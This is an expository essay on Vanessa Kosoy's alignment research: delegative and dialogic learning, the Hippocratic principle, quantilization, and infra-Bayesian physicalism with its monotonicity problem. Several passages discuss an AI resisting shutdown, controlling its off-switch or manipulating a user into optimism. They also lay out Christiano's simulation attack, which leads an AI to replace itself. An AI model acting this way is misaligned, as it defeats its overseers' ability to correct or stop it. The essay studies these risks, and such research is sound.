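Entering rewards by hand is a kind of formal communication, and it would require a person to add up everything they value across the whole universe. An agent that assumes the signal is correct has an incentive to corrupt the person or the channel. If the goal is distant, the signal may carry almost no information until the agent reaches the goal. Kosoy thought formal communication was more realistic for limited tasks, such as putting a strawberry on a plate, than for teaching an AI human values in full.

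Demonstration avoids some of these problems, but she gave an example of its limits. Somebody offers her a game of chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, for a stake of $100. She declines because she would almost certainly lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov sees her decline and can't tell whether she is afraid of losing, doesn't want more money, or thinks there is something wrong with chess. Any of these would explain her choice, but she would want the AI to play only if the first were true.

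She compared this with the difference between finding a solution and checking one. To give a reward, the user only has to judge whether a given behaviour serves their values, which is much easier than producing the behaviour themselves, as a demonstration requires. This advantage explains why she didn't stay with inverse learning after 2017.

Her proposal for combining the two was "Learning by Teaching". It involves two people, an advisor and an operator who acts on the advice. The AI can let them work, take the advisor's place or take the operator's place. It doesn't know beforehand what the advice means, but it can see which advice changes what the operator does.

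In one of Kosoy's examples, the operator receives two networks and has to match their points so that the connections agree. The operator can't always do this, so an AI that only watched might never work out what the task was. If the AI takes the advisor's place, it can guess several possible tasks, offer the answer that would be right for each, and see which answer the operator endorses. It can then do the task alone.

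The people supply their advice and their reactions to it, and the AI infers the goal from these. Some advice could corrupt the operator and do irreversible damage, so the protocol assumes that advice is safe if the advisor might have given it. The example is favourable because anyone can check a proposed matching one connection at a time. If the operator can't check the answer, they may endorse a persuasive mistake just as they would the truth, and the AI's reward would again come from something it can influence.

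Kosoy also asked how irrational a person can be and still have definite values. She suggested allowing for three flaws: a person may be unable to consider some models of the world, may act with a good deal of random noise, and may become corrupt, provided this happens only at a low rate when nobody interferes. Whether a person meets the condition on corruption depends on their surroundings as well as their brain. If somebody sent an emulation of a human brain to aliens who knew nothing about our universe, she argued, the aliens couldn't reconstruct the person's values, because they could put the brain in environments that would reprogram it in many ways.

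### Asking the user

In Dialogic RL, from about 2019, the AI asks the user questions about what they want and believe. It uses the answers to infer a reward function and the user's beliefs about the world.

Kosoy changed the standard of success to match, using *subjective* regret, which compares the agent with the best policy according to the user's beliefs rather than the best one for the true environment. In the pair of environments $a$-safe and $b$-safe, where the wrong first action loses everything, no agent can have low ordinary regret without an advisor. Suppose the user is 90% sure that $a$ is safe. By the user's beliefs, taking $a$ for 1,000 steps earns 900 on average and starting with $b$ earns 100. An agent that takes $a$ therefore has no subjective regret, and one that takes $b$ has a subjective regret of 800. If $b$ was in fact the safe action, the agent that takes $a$ still loses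 everything, but it has done what the user would have done.

The idea already appears in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where Kosoy considers an advisor who is unsure about the environment. She proves that the agent approaches the policy that is best according to the advisor's beliefs, as long as the agent is right to treat those beliefs as calibrated. (Somebody is *calibrated* if things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.) She argues that a designer can't reasonably ask for more than this.

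Users also change their minds, often for reasons that no model could capture. Kosoy handles this by treating the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with their own beliefs and reward function. The players choose actions for the AI, and an equilibrium of this game replaces the best policy. Regret becomes the sum of the AI's losses at each step, as judged by the user at that step.

This lets the AI distinguish two ways a user's goals can appear to change. Suppose a user wants a job abroad but realizes, after talking to people who moved, that they would hate it. They have learned something about what they wanted all along, and the earlier user would have wanted the AI to help them find out. But if an advertiser manipulates them into wanting something else, their reward function itself has changed. The earlier user would have wanted the AI to prevent this, and the equilibrium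 policy gives the AI a reason to do so.

The guarantee depends on realizability. If the user's beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model, a bound on subjective regret promises nothing. Kosoy was worried about an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not good enough at modelling the user to know that it shouldn't. She therefore added a bound on "dangerousness". Take some event $S$ that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better AI next Friday. The dangerousness of a learning policy is

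$$D_S=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{baseline until } S,\text{ then optimal}]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{learning until } S,\text{ then optimal}].$$

Here the baseline is a fairly safe default policy, and "optimal" means optimal by the user's beliefs. The part after $S$ is there to protect opportunities. Suppose the AI in the depot sells the spare parts on Monday to buy faster belts. By Friday it has sorted more parcels than the baseline would have, but the better AI that arrives that day has no parts to repair the machine with. If total utility is 0.7 with the baseline and 0.4 with the sale, $D_S$ is 0.3.

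To keep $D_S$ low even when the AI can't fully model the user, Kosoy proposed treating the user's beliefs as a list of answers to possible questions. The AI draws questions at random, predicts the answers and checks its predictions. If it predicts well, it knows without further assumptions that it will probably predict the answers to other questions of the same kind. It may then act on those predictions. Otherwise, it follows the baseline. However, Kosoy noted that if the AI needs to hear arguments on both sides before it can trust an answer, it would have to be sure that no further rebuttal would change the user's mind, and no number of samples can establish that.

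Low dangerousness would limit how an AI could respond when the user tries to switch it off. Suppose the baseline is to comply. An AI that resists by doing something irreversible to the user loses value permanently, and one that blocks the switch loses value for as long as it does so. An AI with low dangerousness could therefore resist only briefly, if at all. This holds only if the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown.

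### Doing no harm by the user's lights

In March 2021, Kosoy turned the demand that an AI shouldn't make things worse into a separate principle, the *Hippocratic principle*. It requires the AI to do no worse, in expectation under the user's beliefs, than the user would have done alone. A user who already has such an AI can run it without regretting that they didn't search longer for a better design, since by their own beliefs running it is at least as good as continuing to think.

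Formally, for every event $S$ at which somebody might stop and compare the results,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon}^{\text{user}}[V_\upsilon(S)]-\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon}^{\text{AI}}[V_\upsilon(S)]\big)_{+}\Big]\le\delta.$$

The AI has a prior $\zeta$ over universes $\upsilon$. $V_\upsilon(S)$ is how good the situation at $S$ is from the user's point of view, and $\delta$ is a small allowance. The plus sign means that only losses count. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the user alone would reach a value of 0.5 in both. An AI that reaches 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other does better on average, but the left side is half of 0.2, so this AI violates the principle unless $\delta$ is at least 0.1.

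Her example of a protocol that meets the principle is Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user works on a task that can succeed or fail, such as building a defence against hostile AI. At every step they report a *timeline*, which is the chance that they will have succeeded or failed by each future time if they carry on alone. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes imagines a chart that starts with a 0.01% chance of success within the hour, a 0.01% chance of failure, and a 99.98% chance of still being at work. The AI learns from experience what the user tends to do and report afterwards.

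An AI that maximised the reported chance of success would have the same fault as the parcel machine, since it could manipulate the user into optimism. Kosoy's AI instead uses *quantilization*, which means choosing at random among the best few courses of action the user might have taken. If the user alone would become corrupt or hit some other disaster with probability $p$, and the AI picks from the best fraction $\phi$ of what the user might do, the AI's probability of disaster is at most $p/\phi$. In Byrnes's example, the user alone has at most a 1% chance of disaster within the hour. The AI draws five courses of action from its model of the user and takes the one it expects to lead to the best report. The chance of disaster in that hour is then at most 5%, and otherwise the AI probably does much better than the user would have.

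The reports have to cover short periods because people usually want help with tasks they expect to fail. Suppose a user working alone would succeed 2% of the time and, because of some error or manipulation, would wrongly report success another 10% of the time. An AI that looks for courses of action ending in a report of success would find a real success only one time in six. But the user may be confident that nothing will go wrong within the next hour. If they report better prospects at the end of that hour, the improvement is probably real, and the AI can plan the next hour the same way. The user's corruption counts as failure, so the timeline already includes that risk.

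One commenter suspected that an AI with a goal of its own could steer towards that goal through a long series of hours that each looked harmless. Kosoy answered that the AI sets no long-term goal and only tries to get a better report at the end of each period. The commenter accepted this, but noted that it makes the approach depend heavily on the reports. In chess, such an AI would play much better than the user but worse than an AI free to make any move. Kosoy conceded that it might not be able to compete with an unconstrained AI.

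She also used the Hippocratic principle to criticise corrigibility, the property of an AI that doesn't resist being modified by its designers. People want it in case they have made a mistake in the AI's goals. But a mistake that ruins the goals might ruin the corrigibility too, so designers have to assume that some part of the AI is correct. Under the Hippocratic principle, the designer no longer has to write down the right reward, but the AI still has to start with reliable information about the user's policy and preferences, though it may be incomplete.

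### Byrnes's review and the calibrated human

Byrnes reviewed the timeline scheme later in 2021 and found its objective sound. The AI has to predict what the user will do and how the user will later judge the result, and both predictions can be checked afterwards. Setting aside the possibility that the AI might hack the computer it runs on, he thought that if the predictions were accurate, the AI's ordinary output would be no more dangerous than the user working alone. He also thought a small error in the predictions would do only limited harm.

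Byrnes doubted that anybody could get such predictions safely. Suppose the user is writing a post about AI alignment and is about to type a new idea. To predict what they will think of it later, the AI must already have had the same idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes expected this to take an AI that learns which thoughts are worth having, sets itself subgoals and plans its own research. Such an AI might well conclude that it could understand the subject better if it controlled its own off-switch. Kosoy agreed that an AI must be able to learn what to think about, and said that she was trying to formalise this in a setting she called "Turing RL", but she didn't agree that this requirement invalidated her approach.

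Byrnes's doubt is about how to build the predictor, so a better source of reward wouldn't answer it. A commenter on the review saw a problem with the source itself, because the scheme still needs people with certain good qualities, such as being well calibrated about their chances of success. The commenter described Kosoy's method as solving the whole problem for people with many such qualities and then dropping the required qualities one by one. Kosoy said this was pretty accurate, and that the timeline scheme's assumptions about the user were weaker than those of either delegative protocol.

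They are weaker, but a mistake about them can greatly increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the user reports a 0.1% chance of disaster per hour, and the AI picks the best of five courses of action every hour. Over 20 hours, the risk should stay just under one in ten. If the true chance is 2% per hour, the user working alone would face about a one in three risk of disaster over those 20 hours. With the AI's help, the risk could be nearly nine in ten.

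## Values about the physical world instead of the agent's observations

A counter, an advisor's actions and a user's reports all reach the agent as observations. But someone who donates to fight malaria cares about patients she will never see.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists this as the problem of "value ontology". An ontology is a set of kinds of things used to describe the world, such as patients and clinics, or particles and fields. In AIXI and in reinforcement learning theory, the agent's utility function depends only on what the agent observes. Kosoy accepts that such an agent could exist, but she wants a theory that also covers agents who care about things they don't observe, such as the number of paperclips in the universe. She thinks humans are arguably agents of this kind.

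### Averaging over what the agent can't see

The obvious repair is to convert a utility function about the world into one about observations. Let $x$ be the true state of the world, $U(x)$ its utility, and $o$ the full record of what the agent has done and seen. Given a prior that assigns joint probabilities to $x$ and $o$, define

$$u(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[U(x)\mid o\big].$$

This is the conditional expectation of the utility given the record. A Bayesian agent that maximises $u$ on average also maximises $U$ on average. Kosoy's three objections to the repair instead concern what one can prove about the agent in its actual universe and how one can compare it with other agents.

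To prove that an agent can learn and plan in a reasonable time, a theorist has to assume something about the utility function, for example that it is a sum with one term for each person. That may be a natural assumption about $U$, but $u$ depends on every report from every clinic, on how reliable each clinic has been, and on whether their errors tend to coincide, so it may not have this simple structure. The theorist cannot tell from a theory that deals only with $u$ whether the prior preserves the structure.

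Kosoy also objects that the expectation mixes different possible universes, while a regret bound has to hold in each one separately. Suppose a health service's AI decides each month whether to give everybody a medicine with mild side effects. The clinics always report few cases. There is a 90% chance that they are right and a 10% chance that their tests don't work and many people are ill. The table gives the population's health that month on a scale from 0 to 1.

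| Decision | Tests work | Tests don't work | Average, given few reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Treat everybody | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Waiting has the higher average, so an AI that always waits has no regret as measured by $u$, whichever universe it is in. If the tests don't work, though, it loses 0.7 every month as measured by $U$, so having no regret in $u$ doesn't show how the patients in that universe fare.

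Her last objection is that different agents have different observations. A doctor's $u$ would be a function of what the doctor sees of patients, and an AI's $u$ would be a function of the log files it reads, but there is no natural joint prior over the observations of all possible agents. Without such a prior, it makes no sense to say that the AI's preferences agree with the doctor's, which is what alignment is supposed to mean.

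### Rewards on hidden states

One way to keep $U$ is to define the reward on states that the agent cannot see directly, which Kosoy calls "hidden rewards". The designer writes down an ontology consisting of a set of states, a rule for what the agent sees in each state, and a partial rule for how the states change. In the malaria example, the ontology might contain only villages and infected people. A hypothesis adds a complete description of the world, perhaps with mosquitoes and rainfall, and a translation from that description into villages and infected people. The agent receives a reward for each state even if it never learns what the state was.

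This makes learning harder. The clinic example has no traps, since the AI can change its mind every month, but the AI can never learn from the reports whether the tests work. If it treats everybody in a fraction $f$ of the months, it loses an average of $0.1f$ per month in the universe where the tests work and $0.7(1-f)$ in the universe where they don't. Even the best compromise, $f=0.875$, loses 0.0875 per month in both, so no policy has sublinear regret in both universes.

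A branch of learning theory called partial monitoring already classifies such problems when the environment has no changing states, and Kosoy proposes to extend it. She also worries that an ontology can restrict what the agent expects to see, even though the real world may not fit the categories in which someone expresses their values. She therefore looks for "undogmatic" ontologies, which are compatible with anything the agent might observe. In a later review of her 2023 statement, she reported that Gergely Szűcs was working on the theory of hidden rewards.

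### The cost of describing the world from inside it

AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses creates another difficulty. AIXI measures simplicity by the length of the program that predicts its observations from its actions, but physicists judge a theory's simplicity by its equations for particles or fields. Equations for the colours at each point on someone's retina would be extremely complicated.

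A Cartesian agent needs *bridge rules* to predict its observations from a physical theory. These rules specify where in the universe the agent is, how the physical state there produces its observations, and how its actions change the physical state. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to write down than the laws of physics. The agent is treating its own position in the universe as special, a mistake Kosoy calls "Cartesian privilege".

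In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told her interviewer, Filan, that a Cartesian AI might reason strangely if somebody threw a towel over its camera. Because "all pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of observations, the AI needs only a few extra bits to describe a hypothesis in which ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black and a fundamental constant then changes. A physicist would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe to describe the same hypothesis, and would dismiss it at once.

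A Cartesian agent also can't make sense of theories about its own origin. People accept evolution partly because it explains why we exist, and they use it to predict, for instance, that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted, so there is nothing for such a theory to explain.

A learner like AIXI should make only a limited number of mistakes before it learns the bridge rules, roughly in proportion to the number of extra bits, so one could treat the rules as a fixed overhead. Kosoy and Appel answer that a practical algorithm may make many more mistakes. For example, an agent that has to guess a password of $n$ binary digits may need about $2^n$ attempts, although the password takes only $n$ bits to describe. Sometimes even a single mistake is catastrophic.

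### Christiano's simulation attack

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described how somebody could exploit the complexity that bridge rules add to a hypothesis. Kosoy says that thinking about this attack led her to formulate the problem of Cartesian privilege, though she thinks one can justify the problem without mentioning alignment.

1. Some other universe, with fairly simple laws, contains intelligent beings who want to influence ours. They work out that somebody here will build a powerful AI.
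2. They run a simulation of what our AI sees, and write the results somewhere easy to describe in terms of their basic physics, such as the spins of a row of particles.
3. Our AI now has two hypotheses that predict the same observations. In one it is a computer on Earth, and it needs long bridge rules to say which object it is and how its camera works. In the other it lives in the simulation, and a short rule for reading off the spins is enough.
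4. The AI favours the shorter hypothesis. Once it is convinced, the simulators can change what it expects to happen next.

Suppose the hypothesis about Earth takes 1,500 bits to describe and the one about the simulation takes 1,400. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so the odds in favour of the simulation are $2^{100}$ to 1, or about $10^{30}$ to 1. Observations don't change these odds, because both hypotheses make the same predictions for as long as the simulators choose.

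The simulators could make the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program of their choice and something horrible if it doesn't. When the AI replaces itself, nothing wonderful happens, which refutes the hypothesis, but by then the AI has already been replaced. Filan mentioned a version in which the AI never finds out, because the predicted disaster keeps it from testing the prediction. An AI that only makes forecasts is not safe either, since the simulators can choose a false forecast that leads people to do something irreversible.

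Kosoy admits that the scenario sounds absurd, but she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. The argument is about a learner that considers every program, including programs that contain whole civilisations. It applies to a practical system only if that system can represent such hypotheses and reason about the motives of the beings in them.

Defining utility on the physical state is the most direct answer to the value ontology problem, but it has the same weakness. People don't care about quantum fields as such. A paperclip maximiser with a good theory of physics would need another long bridge rule to translate fields into paperclips. An attacker could arrange the particles in their universe so that a short translation maps them to paperclips. There would also be a new version of the towel example, because the agent could suppose, with very little added complexity, that a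 constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

### A hypothesis about programs and physics together

Kosoy and Appel published their answer, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021. A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe without reference to the agent's actions and observations. The agent then locates itself by looking for its own program among the computations the universe runs.

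The theory has two basic sets. The set $\Gamma$ contains every possible assignment of outputs to the programs on some fixed list. (The theory assigns outputs even to programs that never stop, which does no harm because the agent never gets any evidence about those outputs.) The set $\Phi$ contains the possible states or histories of the physical universe. Each hypothesis may have its own $\Phi$, described in terms of atoms, fields or anything else, but all hypotheses share the same $\Gamma$.

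A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of joint probability distributions over $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$. It can leave a program's output completely open and still specify how the physical world would look for each possible output. This is why the theory needs infra-Bayesianism. With a single probability distribution, the method below would count more or less every program as running.

According to Kosoy, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different for different outputs of the program. A toy universe with one program and one lamp illustrates this. The program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. The table compares three hypotheses about the lamp.

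| Hypothesis | Chance that the lamp is lit if the output is 0 | Chance that it is lit if the output is 1 | Does the universe run the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp displays the output | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The lamp is always on | 1 | 1 | Possibly |
| The lamp is a faulty display | 0.2 | 0.9 | With probability at least 0.7 |

One can think of the faulty display as a lamp that shows the correct output 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, its state doesn't depend on the output, and it is lit two times in three. The lamp is therefore lit with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and 0.9 if the output is 1, as in the table.

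### The bridge transform

The bridge transform derives these answers. It adds a variable $\alpha$, a set of the computational results compatible with the physical world. If the output in the toy universe is 0 and $\alpha=\{0\}$, the physical state determines the output and the program runs. If $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, the physical state doesn't determine the output and the program doesn't run.

Take a candidate $\theta$ that assigns probabilities to combinations of an output $y$, a set $\alpha$ containing $y$, and a physical state $x$. Now change the outputs by any function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to itself, and discard whatever probability lands on an output outside $\alpha$. What remains is

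$$\theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\substack{(y,\alpha):\ s(y)=y'\\ y'\in\alpha}}\theta(y,\alpha,x).$$

The candidate belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if $\theta_s$ belongs to $\Theta$ for every $s$. Since discarding can bring the total probability below 1, members of $\Theta$ may have a total below 1, and removing some probability from any member gives another member. The idea behind the condition is that if the physical world leaves an output open, changing that output still gives a physical state that the hypothesis permits.

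Suppose the lamp displays the output, and someone proposes that the output is 0, the lamp is dark and the program isn't running. Then $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, so when we change the output to 1, the condition discards nothing. The result is a dark lamp with output 1, which the hypothesis forbids, so the proposal fails. If the proposal is instead that the program is running, then $\alpha=\{0\}$. The changed output lies outside $\alpha$, so the condition discards everything, nothing is left to violate the hypothesis, and the proposal passes.

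The faulty display's lamp is dark with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.1 if it is 1. The probability that the program isn't running and the lamp is dark can't exceed either of these, so it is at most 0.1. Similarly, the lamp is lit with probability 0.2 or 0.9, so the probability that the program isn't running and the lamp is lit is at most 0.2. The program therefore fails to run with probability at most 0.3. In general, for one program with two outputs, this maximum is 1 minus the total variation distance (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two distributions over physical states.

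If the lamp is always on, both proposals pass, because a lit lamp is permitted for either output. The program may therefore not be running, but the condition never rules out that it is. The bridge transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't, and this asymmetry causes the theory's worst problem.

With several programs, $\alpha$ can also represent partial knowledge. Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when two programs have the same output, and it is lit. The physical world then determines that the outputs are equal, but not what they are, so $\alpha$ contains both "0 and 0" and "1 and 1". Neither program fully runs, even though the physical world contains information about how their outputs are related.

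### How the agent finds itself

An agent's source code is a program that takes a history of actions and observations as input and produces the next action. Kosoy told Filan how an agent could check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares two cases, such as one where it would raise its left hand on seeing a red room and one where it would raise its right. If the physical universe would look different in the two cases, the universe runs the agent's program on the input "red room", so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. The agent can more or less ignore a hypothesis under which its program doesn't run anywhere.

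The agent's source code replaces bridge rules here. A change in physics triggered by a towel needs a very long description, since a camera is a complicated object with no special role in the laws of nature. Evolution also makes sense, because a hypothesis that makes the agent's existence likely has more influence on its decisions. The simulation attack remains possible, but the hypothesis about Earth is no longer heavily penalized for needing bridge rules, so the false simulation hypothesis isn't overwhelmingly more likely.

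In Kosoy's theory, the number of identical copies of a program doesn't matter. Her example is an AI that runs on two servers in separate rooms, then on two servers side by side, and finally on one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. It is hard to say at what point the two copies became one, so she treats the universe as either running the program on a given input or not. But if the universe runs the program on both of the inputs "red room" and "green room", those are different experiences and count separately.

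To choose a policy, the agent considers each one, restricts its hypotheses to cases in which its program follows that policy, and compares the worst-case expected losses (a loss is a utility with the sign reversed). The restriction applies only to histories that the universe has run step by step from the beginning. Somebody might run the agent's program with a false memory of things it never did, and if the restriction covered those cases too, the agent could never trust its memory and so could never learn.

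AIXI could not discover physicalism on its own. It is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so it could never write down a hypothesis that refers to its own program. Kosoy thinks an agent that can experiment on a computer might manage it, but in the interview she said she was still a little confused about this.

As a check, Kosoy and Appel show that the physicalist calculation gives the same losses as the Cartesian one for ordinary hypotheses about an agent and a separate environment, in which nobody simulates the agent in situations that don't occur. They had not proved any regret bounds for physicalist agents. Kosoy expects at least a simple one to hold: if an easy and harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Physicalism was well behind delegative reinforcement learning in this respect, which had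 a regret theorem in 2019.

### Caring about computations

A physicalist agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs and on their outputs. Kosoy and Appel don't let it depend directly on the physical state, because that would again require bridge rules to translate fields into paperclips.

A selfish agent can want the universe to run its own program on pleasant inputs. A paperclip maximiser can assign high utility to the computation of a history with many paperclips, using some theory of physics in which paperclips are well defined. The theory doesn't have to be true. A classical theory may describe paperclips well enough even if the universe consists of quantum fields, and the bridge transform determines whether the universe runs the corresponding computation. The malaria donor's values would require a theory of people and their illnesses. Kosoy and Appel suggest that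 such a "theory of people" is implicit in the human brain.

This removes Kosoy's third objection to the conditional expectation. All agents share the set $\Gamma$ of computational results, whatever cameras or keyboards they have, so a doctor and an AI can have the same utility function even though they observe different things.

A drawback is that a simulation of something counts exactly as much as the thing itself. Filan asked about a quantum universe in which somebody simulates a classical world, and a classical universe in which somebody simulates a quantum world. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent can't prefer one to the other as long as the same computations run in both. She said some people may find this objectionable and others liberating, since they no longer have to ask whether we live in a simulation and whether that would make our lives less real. But this theory can't represent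 the preferences of a donor who cares about sick people and not about simulated ones.

Quantum mechanics is a test for the theory, because the real universe has a wave function instead of ordinary probabilities over states. In the interview, Kosoy described a hypothesis in which every measurable quantity has a definite value. The hypothesis takes the probabilities for each quantity from standard quantum theory and leaves the correlations between quantities completely open. She believed she could prove that the hypothesis reproduces the usual predictions, although she hadn't written out all the details. Szűcs has since published an article on this interpretation.

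### The monotonicity problem

The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. Kosoy's reason is that the world can be described at different levels, such as tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and a finer description may reveal computations that a coarser one missed. An agent that wants to keep learning from finer descriptions can't be certain that it has reached the finest one, so as far as it knows, other programs might be running in something smaller than quantum fields.

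The agent gains nothing from preferring that a program not run, because it plans for the worst case, which is always that the program runs anyway. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that the agent's loss never increase when more programs run. They call this the *monotonicity principle*.

Suppose there are only two relevant programs, one that computes the life of a healthy village and one that computes the life of a village full of suffering. Somebody might assign the losses in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the losses that would guide a physicalist agent with these preferences, if one treats the programs as independent and ignores their outputs. Each is the highest loss that the outcome could have after any number of programs are added.

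| Villages that run | Loss according to the person | Loss that guides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy only | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 4 | 9 |
| Suffering only | 9 | 9 |

The person would rather have no village than a village of suffering, but the agent is indifferent. The agent also has no reason to avoid adding the suffering village to a universe that contains the healthy one. This is a serious defect in a theory meant to handle values about malaria. The theory lets a donor prefer the healthy village to the suffering one, but it doesn't let her count the suffering as bad in itself.

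For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel suggest the loss

$$L_{\text{phys}}=\min_{h}\ \max_{d\,\text{ begins with }h}L(d),$$

where $h$ ranges over the histories that the agent experiences somewhere in the universe and $d$ over complete lives. If one copy of the agent lives a complete life with a loss of 0.2, and another dies early, the formula assigns to the dead copy the worst life it might still have had, perhaps 0.9. The minimum of the two is 0.2, so only the better-off copy matters. An extra copy can never make things worse, however badly it fares. If there is only one copy, its death is as bad as the worst possible continuation. Kosoy and Appel note that this weighs against getting a selfish agent to shut down.

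For agents with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about, and creating another world unconnected to this one is never bad. But most people can imagine worlds so terrible that nonexistence would be better. When a reader asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know."

Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make us so, and that a theory of human values has to describe Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. Another possible explanation was that the formalism is wrong. Keeping only the cases in which as few programs as possible run would remove monotonicity, but this would be incompatible with moving to finer descriptions, and they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. They also suggested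 that because nobody has experienced their own death before, an agent should always give some probability to an afterlife, and might therefore rank death above the worst possible fate. Finally, they suggested accepting the odd consequences.

They also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that served a user's values in this distorted form would choose badly between the end of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds and ignore the bad ones, although it would usually have no incentive to do so. They found one exception, an AI looking for a compromise between Alice and Bob. It might make a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob. I would give this case more weight than the reassurance, since any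 AI that serves more than one person has to find compromises.

### A version without monotonicity

After the 2023 statement, Kosoy proposed a fix in a short post. In the original framework, one starts with a hypothesis about physics and applies the bridge transform, which always lets further programs run. In the new one, a hypothesis $\Theta$ can itself specify which programs run, by assigning probabilities to pairs of a computational result $y$ and a set $\alpha$. It only has to be consistent with the bridge transform in the sense that

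$$(\mathrm{id}_\Gamma\times\mathrm{diag})_*\Theta\subseteq \mathrm{Br}(\Theta).$$

On the right, the bridge transform treats $\alpha$ as the physical state and derives which facts about programs someone could read off from it. On the left, "diag" makes two copies of $\alpha$, one as the physical state and one as the set of facts that are physically present according to the hypothesis. The condition requires this claim to be among the possibilities the bridge transform allows. Unlike the original framework, the new condition does not also include every version in which more programs run.

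In the toy universe, there can now be a hypothesis under which the program definitely runs and another under which it definitely doesn't. If it doesn't run, $\alpha$ is always $\{0,1\}$ whatever the output is, so changing the output contradicts nothing. An agent can therefore prefer either hypothesis to be true, and the person in the villages example can keep her original losses.

The condition still excludes some combinations. Suppose program Q runs only if program P outputs 1. Anyone who could see whether Q is running could infer P's output, so P must be running as well. The condition therefore excludes a hypothesis under which P's output controls Q but P doesn't run. Kosoy adds that, roughly, if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither. She considers the condition well justified and notes that it still holds when one mixes hypotheses or combines them by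 operations similar to "and" and "or", whereas the old condition did not always hold after those combinations.

In her review of the 2023 statement, Kosoy called monotonicity "by far the biggest issue" with physicalism and described her proposed solution as potentially very important. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has since developed that sketch into new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, so the objection that physicalist agents can't regard any computation as bad now applies only to the 2021 version. However, some earlier results need to be rechecked. In the interview, Kosoy's argument that her quantum hypothesis gives the usual predictions relied on monotonicity to make the worst case the one in which the fewest computations run.

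## Inferring a utility function from a policy

Under physicalism, a doctor and an AI can in principle have the same utility function, but somebody still has to find out what the doctor's is. Kosoy's 2017 agent inferred an advisor's goals from the advisor's actions, assuming that the actions closely reflected those goals. Her later protocols start from a person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, and assume much less about how well the person pursues their goals.

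### Every policy is optimal for something

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. As Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, one can define a utility function for any policy that equals 1 if the agent follows the policy exactly and 0 otherwise. The policy is then optimal in every environment. For example, a rock could be described as optimal at lying still, and a chess player who loses every game as wanting to make exactly those moves. One can also explain any policy through the agent's beliefs, by supposing that it expects a disaster if it ever acts differently.

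An AI that accepted such an explanation would be useless. Suppose a donor gives to a malaria charity that wastes the money. The AI would conclude that she wanted to give to this charity, and it could only help her keep giving.

*Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, by Armstrong and Mindermann, argues that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. A short calculation shows one reason it might not. Suppose the shortest description of a policy takes 1,000 bits. A contrived explanation, "the best policy for someone who wants to follow these 1,000 bits", might take 1,020. A sensible explanation, such as "the best policy for keeping the room warm", also describes the policy if it is correct, so it must also take at least 1,000 bits. It can therefore be at most 20 bits shorter than the contrived one.

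### Two ways to score a utility function

For a given utility function, Kosoy measures how hard it is to do as well as the agent by that function, then subtracts the number of bits it takes to describe the function. She uses this difference instead of looking for the shortest overall description.

Kosoy and Appel defined the measure of difficulty in 2021, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, and called it the agent's physicalist intelligence:

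$$g(G\mid\xi;\zeta,L)=-\log\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\Big[L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi,\zeta)\le L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^{*},\zeta)\Big].$$

- $G$ is the agent's program, $\ulcorner G\urcorner$ is its source code, and $G^{*}$ is the policy it actually follows.
- $\xi$ is a baseline distribution over policies, and $\pi$ is a policy drawn from it at random.
- $\zeta$ is a prior over physicalist hypotheses.
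- $L$ is a loss function, and $L_{\text{pol}}$ is the expected loss if the agent followed the policy in question, in the worst case the hypotheses allow. (Calculating it requires the bridge transform.)

With logarithms to base 2, $g$ is measured in bits. If one random policy in eight does at least as well as the agent, $g$ is 3. The source code appears in the formula because some goals refer to the agent itself. Unlike "maximise Alice's happiness", the goal "maximise my own happiness" means something different for each agent.

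On its own, $g$ can't identify the right goal, since no utility function makes a policy harder to match than the contrived one. For PreDCA in 2022, Kosoy therefore added a penalty for complexity, which gives a probability for each candidate utility function $U$:

$$\Pr[U]\ \propto\ \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi)\ge U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^{*})\big]}.$$

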